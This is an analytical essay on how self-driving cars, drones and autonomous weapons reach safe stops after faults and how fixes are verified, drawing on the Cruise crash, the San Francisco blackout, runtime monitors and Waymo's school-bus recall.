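A robotaxi that comes to the edge of its permitted area, or detects a failed sensor, has to reach a minimal risk condition without hurting anyone on the way. Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on a widely used scale of driving automation. According to the NTSB, a Level 4 system should manage its own failures and stop safely, with no driver to take over.

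To stop safely, a self-driving car has to detect the problem, choose a place to stop, get there with whatever parts still work, and stay there until help arrives. It can probably creep to the kerb after losing one camera, but if it loses its steering, it can only brake where it is.

Stopping a faulty machine reduces the risk but does not remove it. Suppose a robotaxi stops in its lane just past a bend, where drivers can see only 80 metres ahead. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 miles an hour, but about 104 metres from 65 miles an hour. The robotaxi is therefore fairly safe on a city street but in great danger on a freeway. Pulling over gets it out of the lane, but the faulty car has to keep moving to do so and may hit someone in its way.

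### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, according to Smart Cities Dive, and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to find out why. Before the collision, the software correctly tracked both the woman and the car that hit her, but it then lost track of her. Carrier Management (2024) reports that most of her body was out of view of the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A side camera could see her lower legs until the final stop, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track her, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

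The software detected a collision but classified it as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. It had also miscalculated the car's position and did not register that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, so there was little to gain by moving. Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors or the maintenance. Cruise commissioned this analysis and, as Koopman (2024) notes, the public version is redacted, but its findings are unfavourable to the software.

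Pulling over is sensible after a scrape on a busy road, but it would drag anyone trapped under the car. Suppose someone is underneath after 2 in every 1,000 collisions in which the software can't determine what it hit. Pulling over every time would drag two people per 1,000 of these collisions. Staying put would be worse only if the stopped cars led to more than two equally serious injuries per 1,000, which is unlikely on a slow city street but possible on a freeway. The right response therefore depends on the road, so a single rule for all collisions will sometimes be wrong.

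In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software because it could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still, according to NHTSA. Regulators learned the full story late. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise at first told some of them only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. Regulators can't demand repairs for faults they don't know about, so repair depends on honest reporting as well as engineering.

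### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They wait at the junction until the worker replies.

Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that some lights failed as early as noon that day and that its cars coped for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more.

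Over 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to fetch the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The figure of more than 1,500 counts stops, though the authority presents it as the number of robotaxis that stalled. Waymo says some of the stops had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic.

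Waiting when uncertain was reasonable for each car, but it caused trouble because hundreds of cars were waiting for the same few people. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote workers, who each take 30 seconds per request and together can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car requests help once every 40 minutes, the workers receive about 20 requests a minute and keep up easily. If a blackout makes each car request help after every five minutes of driving, the queue grows until the average wait is 15 minutes and 600 of the 800 cars are standing still. Doubling the staff would leave 400 cars standing. Reducing requests to one per car every 50 minutes would clear the queue with the original 20 workers.

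Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there need less confirmation. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights also triggers an internal alert. This should work well in another blackout, although marking a region by mistake would make every car there less cautious at once. It may not help in an earthquake, which could also damage roads and cut mobile networks. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman said that regulators should now require "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly".

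### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor, the kind of second program Dietterich and Horvitz recommended, watches the main program and takes over if the machine gets too close to a dangerous boundary. It can be only a few hundred lines long, so engineers can check it very thoroughly and perhaps prove it correct.

Take a driverless truck in a quarry that must never cross the edge of a pit. Ten times a second, the following happens:

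1. The main program proposes a command, such as keeping the present speed.
2. The monitor reads the truck's position and speed, ideally from its own sensors.
3. It calculates how far the truck would travel if it obeyed the command until the next check and then braked.
4. If the truck could still stop before the edge, the monitor lets the command through.
5. If not, the monitor cuts off the main program and a simple back-up program brakes.

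The calculation in the third step is:

*stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)*

At 10 metres a second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the truck needs 13 metres to stop. If its position could be wrong by 2 metres, the monitor should take control when the truck is 15 metres from the edge. The monitor works regardless of why the truck is heading for the pit, so it protects against undiscovered bugs in the main program.

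The monitor doesn't protect against mistakes in its own assumptions. If rain halves the deceleration, the truck needs 23 metres to stop, and a monitor that still assumes dry ground will brake 8 metres too late. Jamming can also defeat the monitor by giving it a false position, as it can with a geofence. The monitor checks only the boundary its designers wrote down. A monitor that keeps a weapon inside a search area can't detect that the weapon is about to hit a school bus there, because recognising the bus would take the same sort of complex software that the monitor is supposed to guard against.

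A simple rule can sometimes work where more complex software fails. The Cruise car detected the collision but misclassified its type. A monitor that kept the car still after any collision until a person had checked the cameras would have prevented the dragging. It would also have left cars blocking the road after every minor collision.

False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. A monitor that runs ten checks a second makes 36,000 an hour. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the monitor will stop a truck needlessly about every 28 hours. In a fleet of 1,000 trucks, that is 36 needless stops an hour, enough that people will soon want to switch the monitor off.

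### Aircraft, boats and munitions

Many machines have nowhere safe to stop.

| Machine | If its motor stops | Usual fallback | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Rolls to a halt | Pulls over or stops in its lane | Traffic behind it, people close to it |
| Quadcopter drone | Falls | Hovers, lands or flies home | People below, an empty battery |
| Fixed-wing drone | Glides down | Circles, then flies home | Needs open ground to land |
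| Boat | Drifts | Holds its position under power | Wind, currents, other vessels |
| Missile | Keeps going until it falls | Steers away or destroys itself | Debris, very little time |

Two accidents in US Navy tests show the difficulty of safely stopping and repairing faulty drone boats. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a test off California the month before. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second drone boat hit the idle one, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Some weeks earlier, another drone boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the sea, where he was rescued.

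Videos confirm the collision, but the explanation comes from an unnamed person who told Reuters that both cases involved a combination of software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The stalled boat seemed to have reached a safe state and was dangerous only because the other boat did not avoid it. The towing accident suggests that crews working close to an autonomous machine should physically disconnect its engine, because a machine waiting for a command can start moving if it receives a wrong one.

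Designers also have to decide what a machine should do when it loses its radio link. A drone can fly home only if it has enough power left. If it has an hour of battery, flies out for 28 minutes and then circles for five minutes waiting for the link to return, it has 27 minutes left for a 28-minute trip back. Landing immediately is also risky, because the drone may be above a motorway.

For a weapon, each choice also has a military drawback. If it flies home, the enemy can turn back a whole attack with a cheap jammer. If it lands, the enemy may capture it and its explosives. If it carries on, it relies on increasingly outdated information. An army that cares most about civilians would choose to have it fly home or land, while an army that is losing would be tempted to let it carry on.

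### Stop commands and self-destruction

An operator can let a distant weapon run until it receives a stop command, or only while it keeps receiving permission to continue. Jamming blocks the stop command, so a weapon of the first type keeps attacking. It also blocks new permission, so a weapon of the second type stops when its current permission runs out. The second design is much safer for civilians but easier for an enemy to defeat.

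An attacker could also use any system that lets an operator stop a machine remotely. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over a mobile network and made it lose power on an American highway while a *Wired* journalist was driving. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Someone who could send a false stop command to every robotaxi in a city could deliberately cause a mass stoppage like the one during the San Francisco blackout.

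Encryption can prevent most forged commands, because the machine accepts only those that carry a secret digital signature. But if 1,000 drones shared one secret code, an enemy who captured a single drone and extracted the code could command the other 999. Giving each drone its own code avoids this, but operators then have to manage 1,000 codes and can't stop the whole fleet with one message. With either approach, jamming can still block the signal.

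Self-destruction is attractive for munitions because it needs no landing place. It works best over empty sea or desert. If a missile blows itself up while flying level at 200 metres a second, 1,000 metres above the ground, the pieces take about 14 seconds to fall and could land nearly 3 kilometres further on, or somewhat less with air resistance. Over a town, the operator has to choose between scattered debris and an intact warhead. The mechanism can also fail, or go off in a warehouse, so designers have to protect people from it too.

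### When many machines fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when many machines fail at once because they share a fault or meet the same condition, like the 1,000 identical weapons in the earlier comparison with soldiers. Comparing two fleets of 1,000 machines shows how such failures affect spares and recovery crews. In both fleets, each machine has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. The machines in the first fleet fail independently, while those in the second all have the same fault, which is triggered in all of them on the same day.

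| | Independent faults | Same fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 10 | 10 |
| Failures on an ordinary day | 4 to 16 | 0 |
| Days a year on which all 1,000 fail | Practically none | 3 or 4 |
| Chance that a machine and its spare both fail that day | 0.01% | 1% |
| Time to recover the machines, at 20 a day | Nearly always the same day | 50 days |

Recovery crews that can handle 20 machines a day would fall short about once every two years with the first fleet and be overwhelmed several times a year with the second. Spares don't help the second fleet, because they fail along with the machines they are meant to replace.

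Real fleets fall between the two. If only a tenth of the failures came from the shared fault, all 1,000 machines would still fail together about once every three years. Besides software, the machines can all depend on one map, one mobile network or, as in San Francisco, one group of remote workers.

Using different programs in different machines, or a back-up program from a different team, helps less than one might expect, as Knight and Leveson showed in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). In their experiment, students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 tests.

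The versions were reliable individually, failing on average on about 7 of every 10,000 inputs, and six never failed in a million. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently, and as many as eight failed at once. Different students had mishandled the same awkward cases in the geometry. Separate versions can still be worth having, since most of the failures did not coincide. However, students solving a small problem may differ from professional teams, and engineers cannot apply the experiment's figures to a modern drone. A different kind of back-up, such as a mechanical stop or a timer, has less in common with the main program than a second program does.

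Releasing updates in stages reduces the number of incidents a faulty update causes. Suppose 3,000 cars each drive 190 miles a day, and a new version has a fault that causes a dangerous incident every 50,000 miles. If every car gets the update at once, there will be about 80 incidents in the first week. If 30 cars run it in the first week and 300 in the second, there will be about nine incidents over the two weeks, and the company will very probably have noticed the fault before the other cars get the update.

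Staged releases can't catch every fault. A fault that depends on a date stays hidden until that date, and by then all the cars may have it. One that appears only near school buses would go unnoticed in a careful release in July, when most schools are closed. An army under attack also can't always wait two weeks for a repair.

### Forces that react to each other

Machines can also fail together when none of them has a bug. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon booksellers asking absurd prices for a textbook about flies. The first seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the second seller's, and the second seller's program set its price just below the first seller's. The prices rose by about 27% each round until one copy cost more than $23 million. Each program did what its owner wanted, and testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

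Autonomous forces on a border could do the same with drones. Suppose each side's software sends out 10% more drones than it last counted on the other side, and the two sides take turns, with one update each minute. Ten drones become about 100 in 24 minutes, without a decision by either government. This is more speculative than the rest of the evidence, because no two armies have yet let software make such decisions on this scale.

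Stock exchanges interrupt loops like this by suspending trading, but no one has the authority to make two rival armies stop. Each army could set a limit in its own software, for instance on how many drones may take off before an officer approves more. A limit of 20 would stop this loop after about eight minutes. Hotlines between commanders would also help, but only if the machines act slowly enough for commanders to use them.

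### Waymo's school-bus repair

A company can correct the software in all its self-driving cars at once, which is a great advantage over human drivers. Waymo's school-bus recall is a good test of how well that works.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, explains the bug. Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The feature was harmless until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and so make the car drive on past the flashing lights.

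Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. The company sent out a repair in stages between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the November update, so the recall included no further repair. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the bug, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

The Austin school district kept finding violations. On 20 November it asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children got on and off buses, and Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). By 1 December the district had counted 20 violations since the start of the school year. It then lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles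 Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports two or three more violations after that, and a total of 24 by mid-January 2026.

Those figures give about 1.3 violations per week of term up to the start of December and, excluding the Christmas holiday, roughly one a week afterwards. The numbers are too small to prove that the repair did nothing, but they are poor evidence that it worked. The later violations may not all have had the same cause. On 12 January, for instance, the car stopped correctly, then drove on because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer.

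A school police officer told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair because human drivers in the district still pass its buses illegally about 7,000 times a year, and nobody has published how many stopped buses either group encounters. But the officer had a point about repetition, since a ticket warns one driver, while a failed repair leaves the same fault in thousands of cars.

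On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a repair was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo also said it would answer the regulator's questions and welcome a discussion of how recalls should work for software that companies keep updating, EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports.

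Neither statement shows whether the November repair worked. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the repair, and the query opened nearly a year after the repair. If there had been 40 incidents in those two months and 60 in the following twelve, most would have come after the repair even though the monthly rate had fallen from 20 to five. NHTSA has the real numbers but marked the total as confidential, according to a Bot Mutiny blog post about the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

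Waymo's record since March is encouraging, because all 519 of Austin's school buses have cameras that would probably catch a violation. But that period includes the summer holidays, and other districts may have fewer cameras. If the record holds, it would suggest that Waymo eventually solved the problem in Austin, some months after it first reported a complete repair.

The freeway recalls went similarly. The cars were repaired and returned to service, and then there were more incidents. In both cases, the company owns every affected car and can update them all within two weeks. Armies will often find repair harder. Some of their weapons sit in sealed containers for years, others are with units that have no secure connection, and a commander may not know which software version each weapon is running.

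### Testing the stop and the repair

To show that a car can stop safely after a fault, engineers would have to cause faults deliberately. They could cut off a camera, a brake circuit or the main computer at random moments on a test track, and count how often the car reached a safe place. Even 300 successes in a row would not rule out a failure rate of just under 1%. If each car in a fleet of 4,000 needed such a stop once a month, about 40 stops a month would fail at that rate. The company would therefore need thousands of trials, most of them in simulation.

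Companies should also rehearse stopping the whole fleet. Waymo could simulate a blackout or an earthquake in which every car in a district sends a request for help at the same time. Regulators could set a maximum wait for help and a maximum time for clearing the road outside a fire station. At a San Francisco hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic in the real blackout, so the city still can't judge how much better the company would handle another one.

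A repair needs a test that is agreed on before anyone sees the result. In Austin, if a repair had changed nothing, there would have been only about a 2% chance of three weeks of term passing without a school-bus violation. Waymo could have kept its driverless cars off the roads at school-run times, tested the new software at those times with drivers behind the wheel, and counted the violations the drivers had to prevent. Three weeks with none, and with enough stopped buses encountered, would have been good evidence for resuming driverless service at those times. Publishing the software version and the number of buses encountered would have let the school district check the result.

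For weapons, testers would have to send the stop command while jamming the link at every stage of flight, and count how many weapons shut down, either on command or on their own when the signal didn't arrive. A separate team would try to forge the command. The army would also need a list of each weapon's software version and a rule grounding any weapon with a known dangerous fault until someone updates it.
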